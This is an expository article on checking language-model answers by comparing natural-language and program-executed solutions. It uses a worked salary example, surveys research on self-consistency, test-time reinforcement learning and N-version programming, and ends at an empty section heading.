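# Agreement between natural-language and program-executed solutions as a check on AI answers

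## Two ways for a model to solve the same problem

A large language model can answer a mathematical or logical question by reasoning step by step in ordinary language. It can also write a computer program, or a set of formulas in a formal language, and have other software produce or check the result. Either method can fail, but if the same model uses both on one question and gets the same answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Researchers can detect this match, called cross-format agreement, without knowing the right answer. They use it to decide which answers to keep and as a reward when they train a model.

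A small problem serves as the example throughout. Maria earns $30,000 in her first year at a job and gets a $2,000 raise each year. What does she earn in total over four years? Her salaries are $30,000, $32,000, $34,000 and $36,000, which add up to $132,000.

### Why check without an answer key

The usual way to check an answer is to compare it with a stored one. Benchmarks do this, and so does a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the stored answer, or label, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 demonstrated the method's potential in 2025.

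Labels are difficult or costly to get in many practical settings, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) points out, and the difficulty grows as models improve. A model that already solves the easy problems learns little from more of them, and the answers to the harder problems it needs are the hardest to obtain. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats this as a fundamental limit on how far training with labels can go. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) asks more broadly how models can keep improving once human judgment cannot keep pace with the number and difficulty of the tasks. A problem that no expert has solved has no answer key, which leaves only the model's own attempts and whatever a machine can execute or check.

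### Prose solutions and program solutions

A prose solution is an answer reached by step-by-step reasoning in natural language, usually called chain-of-thought. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples before each new question and let the model continue in the same manner. With this method, Google's PaLM 540B correctly answered 56.9 percent of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, up from 17.9 percent. In a prose solution, the model works out what the question means, picks the steps, and does the arithmetic, all by producing text.

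A program solution is an answer obtained by running code that the model wrote for the problem. For Maria's salary the code might be:

```
total = 0
for year in range(0, 4):
    total = total + 30000 + 2000 * year
```

`range(0, 4)` gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, the number of raises Maria has had by each year. The Python interpreter, which runs the code, does the sums and gets 132000.

Two groups released papers on this idea in November 2022 and formally published them in 2023. To motivate it, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that if a model gets each addition right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting fifty additions all right is below 1 percent. A program can express the fifty additions as a loop of a few lines, which the interpreter runs without arithmetic mistakes. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *PAL* (for "program-aided language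 models") by replacing one number in each of a set of GSM8K questions with a random integer of up to seven digits. With OpenAI's Codex model, the share of correct prose solutions fell from 65.6 to 23.1 percent, while the share of correct program solutions fell from 72.0 to 61.2 percent. The group also compared 25 prose solutions with their small-number counterparts and found nearly identical reasoning in 16 of them, where the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

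So the interpreter takes over only the calculating. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that an interpreter runs a wrong program exactly as written, so it doesn't catch mistakes made in turning the problem into code.

### Solvers and proof assistants

A Python program has to list the steps in order, but a logic solver doesn't need an order. The model writes the facts as constraints: the first salary is 30,000, each later salary is 2,000 more than the previous one, and the total is the sum of the four. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. The best-known solver in this field is Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which handles logical formulas that also contain arithmetic and other kinds of data.

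*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into three jobs: parsing the text into a representation of the problem, planning the sequence of steps, and executing them. A model does all three when it writes a prose solution, but only parses and plans when it writes a program. If it uses a solver, it only parses, and the solver's answer is guaranteed to be correct for the constraints the solver received.

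Z3 returns `sat` if some set of values satisfies the constraints, and can also return the values. It returns `unsat` if no set does, and `unknown` if it cannot determine which. A badly formed script produces an error message. `unsat` is often the desired result, because it can show that a claim follows from the facts. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first uses the solver to confirm that the facts are consistent, then adds the negation of the claim. In Maria's case, adding "the total is not 132,000" would give `unsat`, so no other total is possible. The consistency check matters because contradictory facts would give `unsat` for any claim.

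A solver can also expose faults that an interpreter cannot. If the model omits the size of the raise, many totals fit the constraints, and a further query reveals the ambiguity. Ye and colleagues used such signals to let their system decline to answer. But a solver works only from the constraints it is given. As Ganguly and colleagues warn, it may return a valid result for the wrong problem if the model leaves out a premise or encodes a different problem.

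With a proof assistant, the model writes a precise statement and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that every step follows. In Lean, the most widely adopted of these systems, a small trusted core called the kernel does the checking. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that others can export a proof and check it independently, and that a proof about a program covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Leonardo de Moura created both Lean and Z3. According to slides from Lean (2026), Z3 was good at finding bugs at Microsoft but brittle for verifying whole programs, since small edits to the code broke its proofs, and Lean began in 2013 as an attempt to combine automated proving with proving by hand.

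Mathematicians now use Lean to reduce repeated manual checking, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). They must first rewrite their work as code that Lean can verify. The rewritten version of a problem or theorem is called a formalization, and it is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is faithful to the English one.

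| Format | Turning the question into a representation | Choosing the steps | Carrying out the steps | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Model | Model | Model | An answer in text |
| Python program | Model | Model | Interpreter | A value, or an error message |
| Logic solver (Z3) | Model | Solver | Solver | `sat` with values, `unsat`, `unknown`, or an error |
| Proof assistant (Lean) | Model | Model | Model writes the proof, Lean checks it | Acceptance, or an error |

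The model does the work in the second column of every row.

### Three ways to get Maria's total wrong

Suppose the prose solution lists the four salaries correctly but adds them up to $122,000 instead of $132,000. This is an execution error, where the steps are right but carried out wrongly. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives "53 - 35 = 8" as a typical case in prose. The program for Maria's salary still returns $132,000, so the error shows up as a difference between the two answers.

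Now suppose the prose is right but the code is wrong. The model writes `range(1, 5)` where it should have written `range(0, 4)`, so the loop starts one year late. Maria's salaries become $32,000 to $38,000 and the total is $140,000. Python runs this without raising an error, but the prose answer is $132,000, so the disagreement is again visible. This is a formulation error, because the model understood the problem but set up the wrong steps. Saparkhan and colleagues give the example of a program that divides where it should take a remainder. Prose can also contain formulation errors, such as a missing step or a wrong equation.

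However, someone without the answer key can't tell from a disagreement which solution is wrong. The program was right in the addition case, and the prose solution was right in the loop case.

The remaining error happens before any calculation. The model misreads "a $2,000 raise each year" as one raise after the first year, so that Maria earns $30,000 once and $32,000 three times. The prose solution adds correctly and gets $126,000. A program built on the same misreading also returns $126,000, so the two formats agree on a wrong answer. Z3 would find the same total from the corresponding constraints, and Lean would accept a proof that the four numbers add up to it.

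| Error | Prose answer | Program answer | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $132,000 | $132,000 | Yes |
| Execution error in the prose | $122,000 | $132,000 | No |
| Formulation error in the program | $132,000 | $140,000 | No |
| Misreading in both | $126,000 | $126,000 | Yes |

Misreadings were common when researchers first reviewed failures by hand. Wei and colleagues sorted 50 wrong prose solutions to GSM8K problems, written by Google's LaMDA 137B model, by how much repair each needed. A calculator alone would have fixed 8 percent. Another 16 percent had a wrong number in an equation and 22 percent lacked one step, which are formulation errors or close to it. The other 54 percent needed substantial rewriting, and almost all of those involved some misunderstanding of the text.

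Running code does not remove that last group. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failed program solutions to questions about financial tables and text. In 47 percent, the program had assigned wrong values to its variables. In 33 percent, the logic of the calculation was wrong, and 15 percent had both faults. They judged the remaining 5 percent correct after all. A wrong value is not always a misreading, since a model can understand the question and still copy from the wrong table cell, but in either case the program has the wrong quantities before it runs. Both counts come from 2022 models that current ones have far surpassed, so the percentages should not be applied to current models, though the categories still apply.

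### Voting, and training on the vote

An older check also works without an answer key, and it needs no program. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many prose solutions to the same question, with some randomness so that they differed, and took the most frequent final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent with 40 samples per question.

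The hypothesis behind it is that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while wrong ones lead to different answers. Slips in adding up Maria's salaries fit this well. One sample gets $122,000, another $131,000, and another $142,000, so none of these answers gets many votes against the correct $132,000. But a misreading can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, because every solution that assumes a single raise and adds correctly gives $126,000.

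The majority answer can also replace the missing label in training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), sampled 64 solutions to each unlabeled question and used the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, an unconfirmed answer treated as correct in training. The model then trained on 32 of the 64 solutions, with a reward of 1 for each solution whose answer matched the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition without any true labels.

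If the most frequent answer is wrong, however, training rewards every solution that reaches it and none of the correct ones. The wrong answer then appears more often in the next round of sampling, and its lead keeps growing. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call this false-popular mode collapse in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

Taking more samples does not help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the vote. One is bad luck in sampling, where the sampled majority differs from the answer the model most often gives. The other is bias, where the answer the model most often gives is itself wrong. In the simple case of only two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a single solution is correct and m the number of samples. The probability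 of bad luck is then at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. The bias does not shrink at all. Take a question on which the model is right 30 percent of the time. By this bound, a vote among 15 samples returns the wrong answer at least 69 percent of the time, and a vote among 65 returns it more than 99 percent of the time. The larger vote is steadier, and what it steadily returns is the error. Nor can one generally detect the bias from the votes alone, because a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one.

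If a model usually misreads Maria's raise as a single raise, majority voting would therefore choose $126,000 by a wide margin, and training on that result would widen the margin. A program written by the same model might avoid the error, depending on whether it starts from the same misreading.

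## When a program counts as a second view

Whether a program repeats the model's misreading of Maria's raise depends a good deal on what was in the model's context when it wrote the program. A view is a route from the question to an answer, used to check another route. Researchers describe at least three different situations as checking by code, and in some of them the program is based so closely on the prose solution that it hardly counts as a second view.

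### What the program starts from

In a fresh derivation, the model writes the program from the question alone, without seeing a prose solution. Saparkhan and colleagues do this by alternately sampling prose solutions and programs from separate prompts. One of their questions asks how long a passenger has to wait for a bus. The prose solution calculates the wait from the fact that the bus always stops at the same number of minutes past the hour. The program converts the times to minutes past midnight and takes the remainder after dividing by the interval between buses. Because the two solutions use different methods, an error in one will not necessarily appear in the other.

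A fresh program can expose all three kinds of error in Maria's total. If it correctly returns $132,000, its answer differs from the $122,000 produced by the addition slip and from the $96,000 produced by a formulation error, in which the prose solution leaves out the fourth year. It also differs from the $126,000 produced by misreading the raise, but the program can expose that error only if the model read the raise correctly when writing it, which isn't guaranteed.

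In a translation, a model rewrites a finished prose solution as code. *Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) uses translation in a filter called PROVE. A model writes 16 prose plans and solutions to a question, and a translator model turns each one into a Python program. If the program's output differs from the answer in the prose, PROVE drops that solution. It then takes a vote among the remaining solutions, or among all 16 if none remain. The training method T³RL, from Liao and colleagues, also uses translation. Its verifier model rewrites a solution's own computations in Python.

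Translating Maria's three wrong solutions into programs exposes only one of the errors. The solution with the addition slip becomes `30000 + 32000 + 34000 + 36000`, which returns 132000 and doesn't match her total. The one that forgot a year becomes `30000 + 32000 + 34000`, which returns 96000, the same as the prose. The misreading becomes `30000 + 3 * 32000`, which also matches. A translation keeps the setup of the prose, so it mainly exposes execution errors. It can also raise false alarms, because a translator that starts the loop a year late will produce an answer that doesn't match a correct solution.

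PROVE nevertheless matched or beat plain voting in nearly every comparison across 13 small models and eight sets of mathematics problems, and the weaker models gained most. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 59.5 percent, while Gemma-2-9B's rose only from 92.0 to 92.7 percent. Toh and colleagues suggest that smaller models make more of the miscalculations that the filter catches. Weaker models may also have gained more because Microsoft's Phi-3-mini translated all the GSM8K solutions into programs. It solves 86 percent of those problems with a single prose solution, while Llama-2-7B solves 30 percent. Phi-3-mini may have fixed faulty steps while translating them, so part of the gain may come from using a better model rather than from running code. When Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions, accuracy rose by 0.9 points from 92.2 percent, which left little room for improvement.

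In answer checking, somebody states the question formally, and a machine tests whether a proposed answer satisfies that statement, regardless of how the answer was derived. For mathematics problems, *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest form, which is to put the answer back into the original equations. If Maria's salaries are written as constraints, a solver rejects both $122,000 and $96,000, but it rejects $126,000 only if the constraints describe the raise correctly. Lean also checks answers when it accepts or rejects a proof that the total is a given number.

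Testing an answer is often much easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers, each used once, into an expression that equals 24. With 1, 4, 6 and 12, finding an expression takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 12 × (6 − 4) × 1 works. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *CodeSteer*, a small model that guides a larger one in choosing between code and text. One of its tools prompts the larger model to write code that checks its current answer. On 37 puzzles and calculation tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, removing that tool lowered the average score from 86.4 to 75.0, on a scale where 100 means matching the best tested method on every task.

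But a model wrote the checker too. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) examines this for rules about strings of characters, with models writing checkers in Python and in the language of SMT solvers. A checker that parses counts as correct only if it also gives the same result as a reference checker on every sample. Python worked better than the SMT language. In Maria's case, a checker that tests only whether the total exceeds four times $30,000 would run without errors but accept all but one of the wrong totals.

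| Arrangement | Starting point | Addition slip ($122,000) | Missing year ($96,000) | Single raise ($126,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh derivation | The question | Exposed | Exposed, unless the program omits the same year | Exposed only if the program reads the raise correctly |
| Translation | A finished prose solution | Exposed | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| Answer checking | The question and a proposed answer | Exposed | Exposed, if the formal statement is complete | Exposed only if the formal statement reads the raise correctly |

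### Programs that calculate nothing

Asking a model to write a program from the question alone does not guarantee that the program will derive the answer afresh. Saparkhan and colleagues show a failure in which Sharon boards a tour bus downtown at 11:45 and the question asks when she will reach the art museum. The 11:45 departure is in the last of the timetable's three columns, where the museum arrival time is 1:30. In its prose solution, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder took the museum time from the first column and answered 12:15. Its Python program paired the same two times in comments, which Python ignores, and the only instruction stored 12:15 as the answer.

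Python ran this without errors, and the answers agreed. However, the interpreter contributed nothing, because the model had answered in prose both times, once as a `#` comment.

When questions are mostly text, models seem to tend to put prose reasoning into code comments. Saparkhan and colleagues observed this in preliminary experiments on HotpotQA, where a question requires combining facts from several passages. Mixing the formats still beat voting on prose alone, and the programs sometimes added a bit of structure, such as an arithmetic step or a helper variable. The gain is hard to interpret. These programs may help simply because a different prompt produces more varied prose, which is useful but has little to do with execution.

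Even when a program does calculate, its decisive step can also be in a comment. Another of the printed failures is a real case like Maria's. A company pays $600 a month and, for staff who have stayed five years, adds 10 percent of the initial salary every year. Sylvie has just completed five years, and the question asks for her annual salary after three more. GPT-4o applied one raise instead of three and answered $7,920 in prose, where the right answer is $9,360. The program calculates the annual salary and the raise correctly, but the model decided the number of raises in English, in a comment saying that the salary does not increase further after five years.

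A firm instruction to use code does not always fix this and can lower accuracy, as Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*. GPT-4o solved 23 percent of Game of 24 puzzles when told to answer in text, but only 5 percent when told to answer in code. It solved 88 percent when they combined the question with the standard prompt of AutoGen, a framework for running several AI agents. The model could evidently write a program that solves the puzzle, but whether it did depended largely on the wording of the prompt.

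In the transcripts, when asked to make 24 from 1, 4, 6 and 12, the older GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tries the numbers in different orders with different operations. GPT-4o-mini proposed an expression in prose, wrote a line of code to evaluate it, found that the result was not 24, and proposed another. Chen and colleagues describe code like GPT-4o-mini's as a form of textual reasoning and suspect that more capable models write it because they are overconfident about reasoning in text.

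Code of that sort is a poor way to find the answer, but it can check one reliably because the puzzle states what the result must be. An expression is right if it evaluates to 24 and uses each number once. Maria's question contains no such target, so a program that prints 132000 tests nothing, even when the number is correct.

Software can spot some of these programs automatically. CodeSteer includes a rule-based script that looks through the code for loops, searches, permutations and the handling of numbers, and then scores its complexity. Without the script, the average score dropped from 86.4 to 77.3, as Chen and colleagues report for CodeSteer. An earlier measure comes from Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*. Part of it is the size, variety and depth of the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its expressions nest. Another part is cyclomatic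 complexity,

V = E − N + 2,

where N is the number of nodes in a graph of the program's possible execution paths and E the number of connections between them. A program without branches or loops has V = 1, and a single loop makes it 2. The lowest-scoring programs in their collection were mostly flat text with very little programming.

Complexity is only a rough guide to whether a program calculates, though. `30000 + 32000 + 34000 + 36000` has V = 1, the same as `132000` alone, so a filter that requires loops would reject the sum even though running it would catch an addition error.

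### Prose before code

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before they give a final answer. When asked for a program, such a model may first solve the whole problem in prose and then write code that reproduces the result. The program is then a translation of the prose solution in that sample's chain of thought, rather than of the prose solution being checked.

This makes it an awkward intermediate case. Suppose the model answers Maria's question in prose and gets $96,000 because it leaves out a year. On a separate run, it reasons through the problem correctly and codes the result, so the program returns $132,000 and exposes the formulation error. A plain translation would have missed the error, but a second prose solution would also have exposed it. Here the code adds exact arithmetic to the second run, and the comparison otherwise resembles self-consistency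 with two samples.

Saparkhan and colleagues report that one prose sample and one program sample agree more often for DeepSeek-R1 than for weaker models. In the data they used to set their stopping rules, the prose and program answers matched 78 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 53 percent for GPT-3.5, and 84 percent for Qwen3-Coder, a model specialized for code. The matching rate alone cannot establish whether DeepSeek-R1's private prose raises agreement, because a stronger model also gets more answers right, and right answers match.

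Training can also make the two formats less distinct. The same group took Llama 3.2 3B, which is weak at writing programs, and had it translate correct prose solutions to 4,000 training problems into Python. They kept the programs that returned the right answer and trained the model on them. Program accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 19.2 to 32.4 percent. At test time the model again worked from the question alone, but it had learned to write programs by training on translated prose solutions.

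Before this training, accepting the first answer on which any prose and program sample agreed gave 47.6 percent accuracy, compared with 46.6 percent for voting on 40 prose samples. After the training, the agreement rule gave 49.8 percent and prose voting gave 51.4 percent. Saparkhan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the weakness of the model, but that doesn't quite explain why the rule beat voting before the training, when the model was weaker. The programs may have begun to make more of the same mistakes as the prose solutions, though nobody tested this. On 500 problems, a gap of one or two points may also be noise.

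### One set of worked examples for both formats

The prompts also link the two formats, though less obviously. Saparkhan and colleagues show the model a few solved problems before each new question, and they use the same problems for both formats, with prose solutions in one prompt and programs in the other. This choice is sensible for comparing the formats, since neither gets easier examples.

Because both prompts use the same worked problems, they teach the same reading of the same phrases. In one example, James buys cattle for $40,000 and "It cost 20% more than that to feed them." The prose solution takes the feed to cost $48,000, and the program multiplies the purchase price by 1.20. If a new question uses a similar phrase with another meaning, both prompts contain the same misleading example. If a worked example had contained a one-time raise, it might have pushed both of Maria's solutions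 towards $126,000. Using different problems in the two prompts would remove this link but make the comparison between formats less even.

### One network behind both formats

The same network produces both solutions, even when the prompts and examples are separate. If prose and code share internal states in that network, a misreading in one of those states could appear in either format.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models represent different kinds of input in a shared space. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which word the hidden state is closest to. They ran Llama-2 on Python programs and looked at 6,923 commas inside lists.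 In the middle layers, the hidden state was closer to the English word "and" than to the list item that actually came next. It moved to the Python continuation only in the last layers.

Arithmetic expressions showed a similar pattern. The hidden states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were more alike than those for unrelated expressions. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of "5+3" and "two plus six", which share only their value.

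To test whether the shared space affects what the model writes, the group intervened in it. Python's `range` function, which also appears in Maria's program, accepts either an end point alone, as in `range(4)`, or a start and an end, as in `range(0, 4)`. The group took 159 calls with only an end point, cut each one off at the opening parenthesis, and added the difference between the model's vectors for the English words "start" and "end" to the hidden state there. At the most effective strength, this made Llama-2 write the version with a start in 67 percent of cases.

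This makes it plausible that a misreading could carry over from one format to the other, but it is far from proof that it does. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, all are now old, and the code experiments covered single words and arguments. Wu and colleagues found that the correspondence between whole functions and their English descriptions was often too abstract and inexact to show up as similar hidden states. A prose solution and a program for the same problem correspond at least as loosely.

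A shared internal state does not mean that the written solutions will match, either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models so that the hidden states of a written explanation would predict a verifier's result. In a task about code, the prediction succeeded 98.6 percent of the time, but the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. A model can therefore contain the right information while its written explanation doesn't reflect it, so finding a common representation does not show whether two solutions make the same mistake.

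Performance differs sharply between text and code, even if the model uses some of the same internal processing for both. In the steering experiments of Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o got 38 percent of multiplication problems right in text and 100 percent in code, but 88 percent of questions about dates right in text and 64 percent in code.

### Testing whether the views are separate

The cheapest test is to change the numbers in the question and rerun the program. This works best if the model has put the quantities at the top of the program under names of their own:

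```
first = 30000
step = 2000
years = 4
total = 0
for year in range(years):
    total = total + first + step * year
```

With `first` set to 31000, the program should return 136000, because each of the four salaries rises by $1,000. A program that prints a constant will still return 132000. This test requires rerunning the original program rather than asking the model for a new one, since a new program wouldn't show how the original got its answer.

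It helps to change every quantity in turn. A model might work out in a comment that the raises add up to $12,000 and then write `4 * first + 12000`. That program still works when the first salary changes, and only trying to change the raise reveals that the model did part of the calculation in prose. For Sharon's bus, the equivalent test is to require the whole timetable as data and then change an entry.

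A program can pass all of this and still have inherited its setup from the prose solution. For example, `first + 3 * (first + step)` responds to new numbers but gets Maria's total wrong every time. A tester can find out how much a translator inherits by giving it a prose solution that omits the fourth year. If the code returns $96,000, the translator follows the prose, and the check will miss formulation errors. If it returns $132,000, the translator has solved the problem itself, and the check is closer to a fresh derivation than its name suggests. Running this test on PROVE's translator would show how much of Llama-2-7B's large gain came from the translator repairing errors in the prose.

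With a reasoning model, one can check whether the final number appears in the visible thinking before the code begins. Another option, where the model allows it, is to generate the programs with thinking switched off and see whether the two formats still agree on the same wrong answers. Shared worked examples need a similar comparison, in which one replaces the solved problems in the program prompt, leaves the prose prompt unchanged, and counts how many of the agreed wrong answers remain.

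## What agreement proves, and what it assumes

Suppose the program passes all of these tests and computes Maria's total itself. A match with the prose solution still doesn't prove the answer is right, since both could have wrongly arrived at $126,000. But the two answers come from different procedures, so their errors should be nearly independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Two independent errors rarely produce the same wrong answer, so an answer that both procedures reach is probably right.

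### From a match to a probability

Two answers can match because both are right, or because both are wrong in the same way. Let p be the probability that both are right, w the probability that both are wrong, and s the probability that two wrong answers coincide. Then the probability that an agreed answer is right is

P(right | agree) = p / (p + w·s).

The formula assumes that two right answers always match, so the comparison has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. It does not assume that errors are independent, but anyone who estimates w by multiplying the two error rates, or estimates s as if the errors were unrelated, adds that assumption.

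The value of s depends on how many wrong answers are possible and how evenly the errors are spread over them. Mistakes in adding up Maria's salaries can produce many different totals, so two wrong totals will seldom match. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1. With four options and evenly spread errors, s is 1/3. If 70 percent of the errors in each format fall on one tempting option, and 20 and 10 percent fall on the other two, s rises to 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

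The table shows how often an agreed answer is right if the errors are independent and both solutions are equally accurate.

| Accuracy of each solution | Open numerical answer (s = 0.05) | Four options (s = 1/3) | Yes or no (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 60% | 97.8% | 87.1% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 78.6% | 35.5% | 15.5% |

Even two solutions that are usually wrong provide decent evidence when they match on an open question, but when they match on a yes/no question, their shared answer is less likely to be right than either solution alone.

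An open numerical answer keeps s small only for errors that scatter. For the single-raise misreading, s is close to 1.

### What a shared misreading does to the numbers

Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 problems twice, once in prose and once by writing a program. It misreads 60 of them, in the same way both times. Apart from the misreadings, 10 percent of the prose solutions and 8 percent of the programs contain an error in formulation or execution, and these errors occur independently in the two formats. When both solutions to a problem contain such an error, they reach the same wrong answer 5 percent of the time.

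The model reads 940 problems correctly, and both solutions are right on 940 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 778 of them. Both slip on another 7.5, which produces about 0.4 matching wrong answers. On the 60 misread problems, neither solution slips in 60 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 49.7 cases, and each gives a matching wrong answer. The two solutions therefore agree on about 828 answers, of which 778, or 94.0 percent, are right.

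Agreement is much less reliable than the accuracy of each format alone would suggest. The prose solutions are right 84.6 percent of the time and the programs 86.5 percent. If all their errors were independent, p would be 0.732 and w would be 0.021, and with s at 0.05, 99.9 percent of the agreed answers would be right. Shared misreadings make wrong answers among the agreed ones more than forty times as common as they would be with independent errors.

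They do so mainly by raising s from 0.05 to 0.74. The probability w that both are wrong also rises, from 0.021 to 0.068, but if s had stayed at 0.05, the agreed answers would still have been right 99.6 percent of the time.

Agreement removes nearly all the slips. At least one solution slipped on 162 of the 940 correctly read problems, and fewer than one of the resulting wrong answers got through. The check doesn't detect misreadings. Ten of the 60 misread problems drop out, but only because a slip in one solution made the two answers differ. A model that never slipped would also be right 94 percent of the time, so the check improves accuracy only as much as perfect calculation would. It also leaves 172 problems without an agreed answer, although one of the two solutions was right on 154 of them.

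### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. Some systems used only two versions and treated disagreement as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red if two programs gave different results. Some engineers also proposed testing critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. This is the same check, also done without an answer key, and it depends on the same assumption.

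Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted 28th program.

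Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. In one, programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. In another, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson believed that neither fault came from an unclear specification. The programmers knew what the task was and made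 the same mistake in geometry or numerical analysis. Two solutions can therefore share formulation errors like these as well as misreadings.

The experiment counted tests on which two versions both failed, whether or not their wrong outputs matched, so it measured w rather than s. Comparing the outputs might have exposed some of these joint failures. Voting could still improve reliability. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. Proponents of the method disputed the original paper, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

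### Why working separately is not enough

A mathematical explanation was already available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. If two programmers chosen at random work separately, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². For any one input, then, their failures are independent. Over all inputs, however, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

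P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability of two people failing together would be the square of the mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So people who never communicate will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others.

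Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. The probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

The gap grows when most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034 percent of inputs, but they do so on 0.37 percent. When one fails, the other also fails 64 percent of the time, because an input that made one program fail is probably hard.

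The same arithmetic applies to solutions sampled from a language model. Separate prompts can make the prose solution and the program independent on any one question, meaning that the random choices in one don't affect the other. Across a set of questions, their errors will still be correlated if some questions are hard for the model in both formats. Deriving the second solution from scratch instead of translating the first avoids copying, but it doesn't remove this correlation.

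### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

One remedy is to make sure that different inputs are hard for the two versions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. Method A now has its own difficulty θ_A(x), and method B has θ_B(x). The formula becomes

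P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. In the example with 1,000 problems, the product of the two means is 0.021 and the covariance is 0.047, all of it due to the misreadings. The covariance can be negative if one method tends to fail where the other does well, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

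Prose and code look promising for this purpose. GPT-4o, for example, was better at multiplication in code and at dates in prose. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each kind of question, and errors are independent within each kind. At the accuracies Chen and colleagues measured, prose and code would both fail on none of the multiplication problems and 4.3 percent of the date questions (0.12 × 0.36), or 2.2 percent of the whole test. Multiplying the overall failure rates, 37 percent for prose and 18 percent for code, would have predicted 6.7 percent.

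This is a good argument for mixing formats, but it relies on all date questions being equally hard, which they surely aren't. A question with an ambiguous date could mislead the model in both formats, and such questions would push the covariance back up. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They also point out that a very different method can make a pair worse if it is much less reliable. This could happen with a model that writes poor programs.

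### Repeating the experiment with language models

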